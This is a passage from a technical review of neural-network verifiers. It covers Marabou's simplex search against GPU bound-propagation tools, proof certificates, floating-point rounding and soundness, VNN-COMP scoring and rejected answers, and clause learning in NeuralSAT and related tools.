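- **Borrowed components.** Where α,β-CROWN relies on Gurobi for small networks or for cutting planes, the proof would need certificates that Gurobi does not supply.
- **A rule for each operation.** A checker has to know why the linear bounds on a sigmoid, a sine or a softmax are valid. Marabou's proofs avoid the problem by leaving such functions out.

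Of these obstacles, only the number of cases has much to do with simplex, and even that advantage comes from tight bounds, which other methods can also provide. On CIFAR-10, the GPU verifier with a tighter relaxation finished behind β-CROWN, but its proof would have had about a fortieth as many cases to check. The settings that make a verifier fastest are therefore poor for producing proofs. A tool could search with fast bounds, then go back over the finished tree and close larger cases with slower, tighter ones. A simplex solver could do this second pass on a tree that a GPU verifier found.

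Marabou is ahead in proof production because its engineering started earlier. It has a published proof system, two checkers and tests on networks of up to 1,750 ReLUs, while the competing formats are newer and the leading GPU tool has no proof format. The competition does not yet reward proof production. The organisers eventually want to make UNSAT proofs compulsory, which would require a format that very different tools can write. Marabou's proof vectors refer to the equations of its own tableau, so other entrants could more easily adopt a tree of activation patterns, with multipliers attached where a tool can supply them.

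## How exact the answers are in practice

A proof checker catches errors in a single run of a verifier. Without one, the user relies on the verifier's overall accuracy. Completeness results do not guarantee that accuracy, because they assume exact arithmetic, while the fast tools all round their calculations.

### A network whose answer depends on rounding

Take a network with one input x between 0 and 5, one hidden neuron h = max(0, x + 100,000,000), and the output y = h − 100,000,000. The neuron is always active, so y = x and y never exceeds 5.

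A 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 significant binary digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers lie 8 apart, so a program that computes h in this format has to round it to 100,000,000 or 100,000,008. The output is then 0 when x is below 4, and 8 when x is above 4. Two queries get opposite answers:

| Method | Values of y | Can y reach 6? | Can y lie between 2 and 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
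| Exact arithmetic | 0 to 5 | UNSAT | SAT |
| Running the network in 32-bit arithmetic | 0 or 8 | SAT | UNSAT |
| Simplifying the network to y = x before verifying it | 0 to 5 | UNSAT | SAT |

The exact answers are correct for the mathematical function, and the 32-bit answers are correct for the program a user would run. Many verifiers replace the stable neuron with a linear function and so give the exact answer. Their UNSAT for "can y reach 6" would not rule out y reaching 6 when the network runs in 32-bit arithmetic. Switching to 64-bit numbers fixes this example, because they are only about 0.000000015 apart near 100 million, but a constant of 10¹⁷ would cause a similar problem in 64-bit arithmetic.

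A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by rounding outwards, with every lower bound rounded down and every upper bound rounded up. In the example, it would place h between 100,000,000 and 100,000,008, and y between 0 and 8. These ranges include every exact value, so the verifier cannot wrongly report UNSAT. But it cannot determine whether y reaches 6, and splitting the range of x doesn't help, because the upper bound on y is still 8 even for x between 0 and 0.001. Outward rounding therefore keeps the answers sound but loses completeness when the margin is smaller than the rounding error.

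Kaulen and colleagues reprint a description in which PyRAT's developers claim that it is complete on ReLU networks and sound under floating-point arithmetic. If PyRAT gets this soundness by widening its bounds, it can be complete only for queries with enough margin.

Ordinary networks rarely contain constants as large as 100 million, so their rounding errors are much smaller. For a neuron that adds n products wᵢxᵢ, the standard bound on the error is approximately

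|computed value − exact value| ≤ n · r · Σ|wᵢxᵢ|,

where r is 2⁻²⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻⁸) for 32-bit numbers and 2⁻⁵³ (about 10⁻¹⁶) for 64-bit numbers. With 50 products whose absolute values add up to 100, the 32-bit error is at most about 0.0003, and usually far less. The bound holds whatever order the machine adds the products in. Later layers can magnify the error, but a property that holds with a comfortable margin is unlikely to fail because of it.

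### Arithmetic and tolerances in each family

Marabou searches in floating point, as Reluplex did. In the first test of Marabou's proofs, its checker rejected only about one leaf in 19,000, but about one proof in seven contained a rejected leaf. These numerical problems never changed an answer in this test.

In pipelines that use Gurobi, solver tolerances add to the rounding error. By default, Gurobi accepts solutions that violate a constraint by up to 10⁻⁶, and treats a 0/1 variable as an integer if it is within 10⁻⁵ of 0 or 1. In MIPVerify's encoding, the constraint y ≤ u·a forces a neuron's output y to zero when the 0/1 variable a is 0. If the bound u is 1,000, Gurobi accepts a = 10⁻⁵ as 0, but the constraint still allows an output of 0.01.

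A tolerance like this enlarges the set of solutions, so it tends to produce false counterexamples, which a user can detect by running the network on them. Rounding errors in bounds are more dangerous because they could lead to a false proof, which leaves no counterexample to test. If rounding puts the computed upper bound of a neuron's input just below zero when the true bound is just above, the verifier treats the neuron as inactive and ignores some of the network's real behaviour. The resulting error is tiny unless a later layer multiplies it by a very large weight.

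α,β-CROWN runs in either 32-bit or 64-bit floating point, according to its developers' description in Brix and colleagues. The 64-bit format reduces rounding error by a factor of about 500 million, but each number takes twice the memory, so roughly half as many subproblems fit on the GPU. Unlike PyRAT's developers, the α,β-CROWN team makes no claim of floating-point soundness in its competition descriptions. The Marabou team makes none either.

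### Networks and inputs chosen to exploit rounding

These floating-point errors can be exploited to make verifiers return wrong answers. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming on trained image classifiers. They searched for images close to the point where the verifier's answer changes from robust to not robust, and found adversarial examples there for images that the verifier had declared robust. They also constructed a network that made an incomplete verifier return a wrong result.

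In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) designed a network to fool the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. The network contained numbers of very different sizes, much like the example above. A particular input pattern could switch it to different behaviour, and the verifier missed this. As a defence, Zombori and colleagues proposed making very small random changes to the weights before verification, which disrupts the cancellation that hides the second behaviour but barely affects an ordinary network.

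The two studies concern different risks. Someone verifying their own network has little reason to fear a planted fault, and the errors in Jia and Rinard's approach occur near the boundary of the robust region. A regulator or customer verifying a supplier's network has to consider that the supplier may have designed it to pass.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) extends the argument to verifiers that handle their own rounding correctly. Such a verifier bounds the output the network would produce in exact arithmetic. The deployed program may add numbers in another order or use a different precision, so its output can fall outside the proven bounds, as 8 does in the example. The paper describes networks that detect features of the machine they run on and change their behaviour in response, and it reports that all the verifiers it tested were vulnerable. It also argues that guaranteeing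 the deployed program's output takes significantly more computation than bounding the exact function.

*TorchLean* is one attempt to close this gap. It defines 32-bit arithmetic inside Lean, so a theorem can refer to the rounded computation as well as the exact one. The user still has to check that the deployed machine follows the same definition.

### Marabou's rejected answers in 2024

The largest set of rejected answers from an SMT solver came from Marabou in the 2024 competition, and none of these attacks explains it. Marabou answered 1,077 of the 1,080 queries in safeNLP, the benchmark of sentence classifiers, and the organisers rejected 402 of those answers (37%). On the other 11 benchmarks in the regular track, they rejected one of its 720 answers.

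Brix and colleagues do not give a cause. They list the rejections under a heading that covers both incorrect results and missing counterexamples, but their tables narrow down what went wrong. α,β-CROWN answered every safeNLP query without a rejection, with 421 UNSAT and 659 SAT answers. If those answers are right, the 402 rejections break down as follows:

| Correct answer | Marabou accepted | Marabou rejected | What Marabou must have returned |
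|---|---|---|---|
| UNSAT | 300 | 118 to 120 | SAT, with no valid counterexample |
| SAT | 375 | 282 to 284 | UNSAT, or SAT with no valid counterexample |

The ranges arise because Marabou left three queries unanswered, at least one of which was UNSAT.

A fault in how Marabou wrote its counterexamples could explain the rejections in the second row, and NeuralSAT and CORA lost many points to similar faults that year. It could not explain the first row, where no counterexample exists. Rounding is also unlikely, because the safeNLP networks have 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, which leaves little room for errors to accumulate. Some of the rejected answers were also on very easy queries, including one on which α,β-CROWN and nnenum each returned UNSAT within 0.3 seconds of their start-up time. A mistake in how the competition entry read the queries would fit both rows, because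 Marabou would then have solved slightly different problems from the ones the organisers posed.

A fault in reading queries is little evidence against simplex itself, but it affects the user just as much, and a proof certificate would expose it only if the checker read the original query independently. The errors in the first row are at least all false alarms, which anyone can detect by running the network. The published tables do not show whether many of the answers in the second row were UNSAT. If they were, the entry declared unsafe classifiers safe.

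Marabou's only other rejection was on ACAS Xu. The order of the instances suggests that the query was property 7, which Reluplex had failed to solve in 2017. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT both found counterexamples to it, and α,β-CROWN did so within half a second of starting up.

The wrong UNSAT answers on vision transformers occurred on queries that Marabou passed to Gurobi after computing bounds with a form of bound propagation, according to the Marabou team in the same report.

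Although Gurobi receives only a relaxation of these networks, an "infeasible" result should still be a proof. A wrong answer means that the bounds or the encoding excluded some real behaviour, or that Gurobi's arithmetic failed. The team did not say which, only that it was looking into the problem. It did not mention Marabou's own simplex search when explaining the failure, so the failure is better evidence against combining tools without checks than against SMT search.

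### How wrong proofs can escape the competition

A tool may be unsound even if few of its answers are rejected. In 2024 the organisers rejected two answers from nnenum and none from α,β-CROWN or PyRAT. But they can reject a wrong UNSAT answer only if another tool finds a counterexample, which may be hard to do.

The vision-transformer benchmark shows how large this blind spot can be. Its proposers removed every candidate image on which an attack with 1,000 random restarts succeeded. A program that answered UNSAT to all 200 queries without analyzing the networks could have scored 2,000 points, while α,β-CROWN earned 840 for its 84 proofs. The cifar100 proposers deliberately kept some images with counterexamples. There, the same program would have lost 4,800 points on the 32 queries that α,β-CROWN showed to be SAT, and could have earned at most 1,680 on the rest.

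Because the penalty for a detected error is 15 times the reward for a correct answer, guessing raises the average score only if the guess is right more than 15 times in 16, about 94% of the time. This discourages guessing on benchmarks with many known counterexamples, but not on those where proposers have removed nearly all of them.

Some wrong answers may have gone unpenalised even where counterexamples were available. The tllverifybench benchmark has 32 queries, and five tools each produced 17 counterexamples that the organisers accepted. At most 15 queries can therefore be UNSAT, yet the organisers credited NeVer2, a verifier from Italian and British universities, with 23 proofs and no penalty. Unless some of the accepted counterexamples were invalid, at least eight of those proofs were wrong. Penalties for eight wrong answers would have lowered NeVer2's score on this benchmark from 320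 to −960.

The published results also label four queries in the cora benchmark UNSAT although no tool had an accepted proof for them. The only answer was a SAT from the tool CORA, which was rejected, so the label means only that nobody supplied a valid counterexample. For later editions, Brix and colleagues suggest a more rigorous evaluation of soundness and plan to score badly formatted results as errors worth zero points, so that a formatting mistake no longer looks like a wrong answer.

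*Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2024) introduced SoundnessBench, a benchmark for detecting false proofs. Its networks are trained to have counterexamples at known inputs that are hard for ordinary attacks to find. Any UNSAT answer on such a query is therefore wrong, and no other tool has to find a counterexample to reveal the error. The paper reports that the benchmark exposed bugs in existing verifiers.

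Three of SoundnessBench's six developers were on the α,β-CROWN team that year, and that team also discovered Marabou's errors on vision transformers. This conflict of interest doesn't weaken this kind of evidence much, because anyone can check a hidden counterexample by running the network on it. However, SoundnessBench measures only whether a tool makes false claims, so a verifier that answers "unknown" to every query would pass. Comparing the three families would also require counting the queries each tool can prove.

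### Counterexamples that fail on another machine

SAT answers can also be inexact. The organisers check a counterexample by running its input through the network with ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running ONNX networks. In 2024 and 2025 they ignored the outputs the tools reported, because some were missing and others differed from what ONNX Runtime computed.

In 2025 the result of this check depended on the machine, as Wu (2025) explained for the organisers in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*. Processors can add the same numbers in different orders, and some perform a multiplication and an addition with one rounding instead of two. If a violation requires y ≥ 2.5, one machine may compute exactly 2.5 while another computes 2.4999998, the nearest 32-bit number below it.

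The organisers therefore published two sets of results, one with no tolerance for checking counterexamples and one with a small tolerance. The only change in the ranking was that NNV and nnenum, in fifth and sixth place, swapped positions. Borderline counterexamples so had little effect on the overall comparison, although a tool can lose 160 points on each one, the difference between the scores for a correct answer and a wrong one.

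Neither scoring rule is clearly right. With no tolerance, a tool can lose points because the organisers' machine rounds differently from its own. With a tolerance, an input that comes close to a violation can count as a counterexample even if the property holds in exact arithmetic. A tolerance of one millionth, for example, would accept 2.4999998 as a violation. The scoring then has to avoid penalising any tool that may have correctly proved UNSAT on the same query.

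The competition checks a counterexample by running the network in rounded arithmetic, whereas a proof in exact arithmetic applies to the mathematical function. On the one-neuron network above, an exact verifier would answer UNSAT to "can y reach 6". The organisers could mark that answer wrong and deduct points because another tool submitted x = 5 as a counterexample, though real benchmarks seldom come so close to the boundary.

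### What exact arithmetic costs

General-purpose SMT solvers usually compute with fractions of unlimited precision and are known partly for being exact. Reluplex gave up exact arithmetic for speed. The general solvers that Katz and colleagues compared with it did badly, but they also lacked direct support for ReLUs, so the experiment doesn't measure how much exact arithmetic alone slows a solver.

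Exact simplex takes a lot of computation because the numbers it stores can be very long. They are ratios of determinants, which are sums of products with one factor from each equation. Suppose the weights of an ACAS Xu network are 24-bit whole numbers after scaling. Each of the network's 305 neuron equations then contributes up to about 27 bits, so a single determinant may need more than 8,000 bits, compared with 64 for an ordinary floating-point number. Most values will be shorter than this worst case, but each pivot rewrites many of them, and their varying lengths make them hard to process efficiently on a GPU.

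Checking a counterexample exactly is much easier, because running a network needs only additions, multiplications and comparisons. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights in seven layers, and the numbers grow by a few dozen bits per layer, so an ordinary computer can evaluate it with exact fractions almost instantly. This shows whether the mathematical function violates the property, but the deployed program may behave differently.

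For UNSAT answers, the practical compromise is to search in floating point and check only the finished proof in exact arithmetic. Imarabou, the exact checker for Marabou's proofs, took about 106 seconds per proof on robot-navigation queries. In a separate experiment on such queries, Marabou took about half a second to find a proof. If the two sets of queries are comparable, exact checking takes roughly 200 times as long as the search, although a faster exact checker should be possible.

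SMT solvers therefore have a smaller advantage in exactness than their reputation suggests. The fast ones round during the search just as GPU tools do, and Marabou's competition record in 2024 was worse than α,β-CROWN's. For the queries on which proof production works, Marabou can produce a proof that someone can check exactly afterwards. A user who needs assurance about the deployed network must also allow for rounding when that network runs. One way is to verify a stricter property than necessary, for example that y stays below 2.49 when the real limit is 2.5, and to show that rounding cannot change the output by as much as 0.01.

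## Does SMT-style search need simplex?

An SMT verifier pairs a logical search over ReLU cases with an arithmetic solver that tests each combination. Reluplex and Marabou use simplex as the solver, but any sound method of detecting impossible combinations can take its place.

Modern SMT solvers organise the search with a scheme called DPLL(T). The letters are the initials of the four researchers behind the original algorithm, and T stands for the theory, which here is linear arithmetic. Each neuron gets a true-or-false variable that records whether it is active, and the solver repeats four operations:

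- **Decide:** pick an undecided neuron and guess its state.
- **Propagate:** set every neuron whose state now follows from the known clauses. A clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold.
- **Test:** ask the arithmetic solver whether the current states are possible together.
- **Learn:** if they are not, work out which guesses caused the conflict, record a clause that forbids that combination, and go back.

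The solver may also restart, dropping all its guesses but keeping the clauses. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* argues that Reluplex gave up much of this. Reluplex leaves the ReLU alternatives to the arithmetic solver and splits only on demand, so the search has little to learn from. Marabou inherited the design, and Wu and colleagues were still adding clause learning when they described version 2.0. The advantages Marabou's developers claim (flexible queries, joint reasoning and proofs) therefore come mostly from its constraint language and its arithmetic.

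### One run of NeuralSAT

NeuralSAT, by contrast, keeps the full DPLL(T) search and tests most cases with bound propagation, which runs on a GPU for large networks. It still uses linear programming at each step. Gurobi first checks whether the linear constraints from the decided neurons have a solution, then uses them to narrow the input ranges. Bound propagation uses those ranges to bound the output and the hidden neurons.

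The developers illustrate the loop on a network with inputs x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between −2 and 2. Its hidden neurons are h₁ = max(0, −0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and its output is y = −h₁ + h₂ − 1. The query is whether y can be positive.

| Step | States so far | What the arithmetic shows | What the search does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | y ≤ 1 | Guesses that h₂ is inactive |
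| 2 | h₂ inactive | y ≤ −1, so no violation | Learns the clause "h₂ is active" |
| 3 | h₂ active | y ≤ 0.5, and h₁ must be active | Sets h₁ to active without guessing |
| 4 | Both active | No solution | Has no guess left to undo, so returns UNSAT |

In step 3, h₂ can be active only if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. Since x₁ is at most 1, x₂ cannot be negative. The input of h₁ is then at least 0.5, so h₁ must be active. After every bounding pass, NeuralSAT looks for forced states like this, which takes about 4% of its running time on average. In step 4 the network is linear, with y = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3, which is at most −0.5.

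Gurobi narrowed x₂ and found the final contradiction, but neither step needs simplex. The bound on x₂ follows from a one-line formula like the one that relaxed clipping uses, and a single backward pass gives y ≤ −0.5.

### How a learned clause prunes the search

In that run the learned clause did nothing special, because any branch-and-bound tool would also have tried "h₂ active" next. Clauses help when a conflict has little to do with the most recent guesses. NeuralSAT's developers give an example with five neurons and four known clauses:

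- If neuron 1 is active, neuron 2 is active.
- If neuron 1 is active and neuron 5 is inactive, neuron 3 is active.
- If neuron 2 is active, neuron 4 is active.
- Neurons 3 and 4 are not both active.

Suppose the solver's third guess is that neuron 5 is inactive and its sixth is that neuron 1 is active. Propagation then makes neurons 2, 4 and 3 active, which violates the last clause. Tracing the chain backwards shows that only these two guesses caused the conflict, so the solver learns the clause "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 5 is active". It returns to the third guess, discards the later ones, and immediately sets neuron 1 to inactive. Plain branch and bound would not learn this clause, and could run into the same conflict under each of the three other combinations of the fourth and fifth guesses.

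Shorter clauses are more useful. If the arithmetic solver reports only that the current states are impossible, the safe clause has to list every guess on the path, so it rules out only a combination the search was about to leave anyway. Simplex gives a better explanation because its multipliers show which constraints produced the contradiction. When Marabou closes a case, *PICID* uses this information to trace the proof back to the guesses it depends on and turns those guesses into a clause with its own shortened proof.

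Bound propagation explains conflicts less directly than simplex does. In Marabou, a split only changes a limit on a variable, so a split that the proof never uses can be left out of the clause. In a backward pass, a split also changes the neuron's slope, so a β of zero does not show that the split was unnecessary. A GPU tool could check whether the split was needed by treating the neuron as undecided and bounding the case again. It could test many neurons this way in one batch, and so also learn short clauses, with some extra computation.

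On the largest network tested, which has 62,464 neurons, NeuralSAT's learned clauses involved 16 neurons on average. Its developers calculate that such a clause can rule out 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ activation patterns. That is only one pattern in 65,536, and the search would never have reached most of the excluded patterns.

Clauses can also carry over from one query to the next. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a verifier that reuses its clauses in later, narrower versions of the same query. A combination of states that is impossible when each pixel can move by 0.1 is still impossible when each can move by 0.05, though the reverse does not hold. At each node of the search, the verifier runs bound propagation and then uses a SAT solver, a program for purely logical formulas, to check whether the inherited clauses rule the node out or force further states. This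 method does not depend on simplex, and it would suit tools such as VeriX, which query one classifier many times.

### What the experiments measure

NeuralSAT's developers tested restarts on 60 hard queries about variants of a CIFAR-10 classifier, with a limit of 30 minutes each. They had removed queries that α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB could solve within 20 seconds. The full version of NeuralSAT could restart up to three times per run, after 300 branches or 50 seconds. It solved 58 queries, while a version without restarts solved 38. Restarting reduced the median number of decisions by 9%.

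The experiment did not include a version without clause learning, so it does not show how much the clauses contributed. The developers argue that restarts work because learned clauses survive them, and that otherwise a restart would only repeat the run with a different random seed. But a different seed can help too. If an unlucky order of splits causes half of all attempts to get stuck, at least one of four independent attempts will succeed about 94% of the time. α,β-CROWN solved all 60 queries without comparable clause learning, but its settings were tuned for each benchmark and NeuralSAT's were not.

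A second experiment separates more of the components. Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, extended NeuralSAT into a tool called VeriStable. It works on up to 4,000 branches at once. It also runs a step called stabilisation, in which Gurobi tries to prove that undecided neurons have only one possible state in the current part of the tree. The benchmark had 51 hard queries on handwritten digits, with a limit of 900 seconds each:

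| Version | Queries solved | Average time, counting timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 867 s |
| With stabilisation | 6 | 833 s |
| With parallel branches | 14 | 713 s |
| With parallel branches and restarts | 17 | 741 s |
| With parallel branches and stabilisation | 38 | 431 s |
| With all three | 48 | 330 s |

The parallel version solved 3 more queries with restarts, 24 more with stabilisation, and 34 more with both. The largest improvement in an SMT-style verifier therefore came from better arithmetic, done by Gurobi. Again, no version ran without clause learning. α,β-CROWN solved 40 of the 51 queries, but the comparison is biased against it because Duong and colleagues had removed every query that it or MN-BaB could solve in 200 seconds.

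Comparisons with Marabou do not settle the question either. In the NeuralSAT experiments, the 2021 version of Marabou was slightly ahead on small networks, with 138 proofs to NeuralSAT's 137 on ACAS Xu and 35 to 34 on digit classifiers. Marabou returned errors on the larger CIFAR-10 networks, so NeuralSAT's lead there reflects both Marabou's failure to load networks and differences in search.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT took the top two places in the 2024 and 2025 competitions. They organise the search differently, but both compute bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, and they finished close together. Marabou's 2024 entry scored far lower. This suggests that how a verifier does its arithmetic matters more than how it organises its search, although the tools differ in many other ways.

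### Marabou and α,β-CROWN as mixed designs

Marabou already does much of its computation without simplex. By default, it propagates bounds at each new search state with the CROWN analysis (also known as DeepPoly). Wu and colleagues list seven bound-propagation analyses, four of which call an external linear-programming solver. They say that DeepSoI can be faster with an external solver than with Marabou's own simplex engine.

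Marabou's 2024 competition version also mixed methods, combining bound propagation with Split-and-Conquer and sending the vision-transformer queries to Gurobi. When a network has ten inputs or fewer, Split-and-Conquer by default splits the input ranges instead of the ReLUs, so on ACAS Xu it resembles the input splitting of BaBSB. The published results include only answers and running times, so readers cannot tell from them how much of the work the simplex engine did.

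α,β-CROWN has moved the other way, and the cutting planes that it derives from closed subproblems are close relatives of learned clauses. Write a₁ and a₅ for the 0/1 variables of neurons 1 and 5 in the mixed-integer encoding. The clause "neuron 1 is inactive or neuron 5 is active" becomes

(1 − a₁) + a₅ ≥ 1, or a₁ ≤ a₅.

As a clause, it has no effect until the search fixes one of the two neurons, but as a cut it also applies in the relaxation, where variables can be fractional. If a₅ is 0.3, then a₁ is at most 0.3, and the constraint h₁ ≤ u·a₁ limits the neuron's output to 0.3u before any split. But long clauses make weak cuts. With 16 neurons, the sum on the left has 16 terms and only has to reach 1, which is easy when each term is around 0.5. Short explanations of conflicts are therefore valuable in both designs.

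### Luna

Simplex-based solvers are usually CPU programs written in C++, while the strongest bound propagation has been available only in Python. In *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, LeCates and Wu (2026) describe Luna as the first C++ implementation of α-CROWN with a stable interface for other programs. Wu is also the first author of the Marabou 2.0 paper. Luna runs on CPUs and GPUs, and a C++ verifier can call it without starting Python.

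A comparison of Luna with auto_LiRPA covered 11 of the 16 regular benchmarks from the 2025 competition. Both tools took 20 optimisation steps per bound, with a limit of 300 seconds. On a machine with 40 CPU cores, Luna's bounds were tighter on average on five benchmarks, equal on four and slightly looser on two. Most of the differences were under 3%. The largest was on the taxiway benchmark, linearizenn, where Luna's output ranges were about 10% narrower. Luna returned bounds for 1,974 of the 2,004 queries and auto_LiRPA for 1,887. These counts include queries whose bounds did not prove the property.

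The table gives average seconds per query for some of the benchmarks. The CPU averages cover only queries that both tools finished.

| Benchmark | Luna, CPU | auto_LiRPA, CPU | Luna, GPU | auto_LiRPA, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 0.47 | 5.10 | 2.27 | 8.38 |
| ACAS Xu | 1.41 | 6.19 | 3.94 | 13.06 |
| Malware classifiers | 4.26 | 5.30 | 2.80 | 7.70 |
| Digits and photographs (cora) | 8.37 | 9.53 | 5.25 | 11.93 |
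| Residual image classifiers (cifar100) | 44.88 | 136.59 | 13.32 | 25.37 |

Much of Luna's advantage on small networks comes from its shorter start-up time. On trivial networks, Luna took 0.53 seconds and auto_LiRPA took about 4.8. Subtracting those times from the CPU results makes auto_LiRPA faster on five of the 11 benchmarks, including cora and the malware classifiers. Luna's lead on the residual networks is too large for start-up time to explain. A verifier that calls either library thousands of times in one run starts it only once, so the residual networks are the better guide for large problems.

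On ACAS Xu, both tools ran faster on the CPU than on the GPU, an Nvidia A100 with 80 GB of memory. A CPU solver with strong bound propagation would therefore lose little speed by not using a GPU on networks of that size.

LeCates and Wu describe adding Luna to a complete verifier such as Marabou as ongoing work. This may be the nearest thing to a GPU version of Marabou, since none appears to have been published. The combination could work well because Luna does not include β-CROWN's multipliers for split conditions. Simplex keeps those conditions as ordinary limits, so it could close cases that Luna's backward pass leaves open. However, Luna does not yet produce proofs. LeCates and Wu list this among its next steps, and until they add it, Marabou could not certify a case that it had closed with Luna's bounds.

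### What simplex still adds

Simplex can decide whether many constraints have a common solution, while bound propagation may stop before it finds the right multipliers. NeuralSAT keeps a linear program for this kind of check, and VeriStable gained most from using more linear and mixed-integer programming. But both tools call Gurobi, and VeriStable uses it selectively, with the benefit mostly near the top of the search tree. These results support having such a solver available, but give little support for running simplex on every case.

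When the constraints have a solution, simplex also returns a point that satisfies them all. DeepSoI starts its repairs from that point, and Wu and colleagues state that the procedure provably converges to a counterexample if one exists. The corner of the input box that minimises a propagated bound is a poorer starting point because it may break the split conditions or some of the output conditions. GPU tools compensate with gradient attacks, although such attacks missed the robot loops that Marabou found.

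Warm starts are another advantage of simplex, and Marabou 2.0 uses them better than its predecessor did. Before the search begins, it adds a variable a for each ReLU with input z and output h, where h − z = a and a ≥ 0. Setting a ≤ 0 then selects the active case, and setting h ≤ 0 selects the inactive case. A split therefore changes only bounds instead of adding an equation, and backtracking only restores the old bounds. Wu and colleagues found that this cut the simplex engine's running time by more than 50%. Because the same equations hold everywhere in the tree, the solver can keep its tableau after a long backjump or a restart, which suits clause learning. The design does not help a search that explores thousands of branches at once, because each branch would need its own starting point.

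The multipliers may be the most useful of these, because PICID uses the same recorded multipliers to certify a closed case and to shorten the clause learned from it. Nobody appears to have connected a GPU tool's multipliers to both a proof format and a clause learner.
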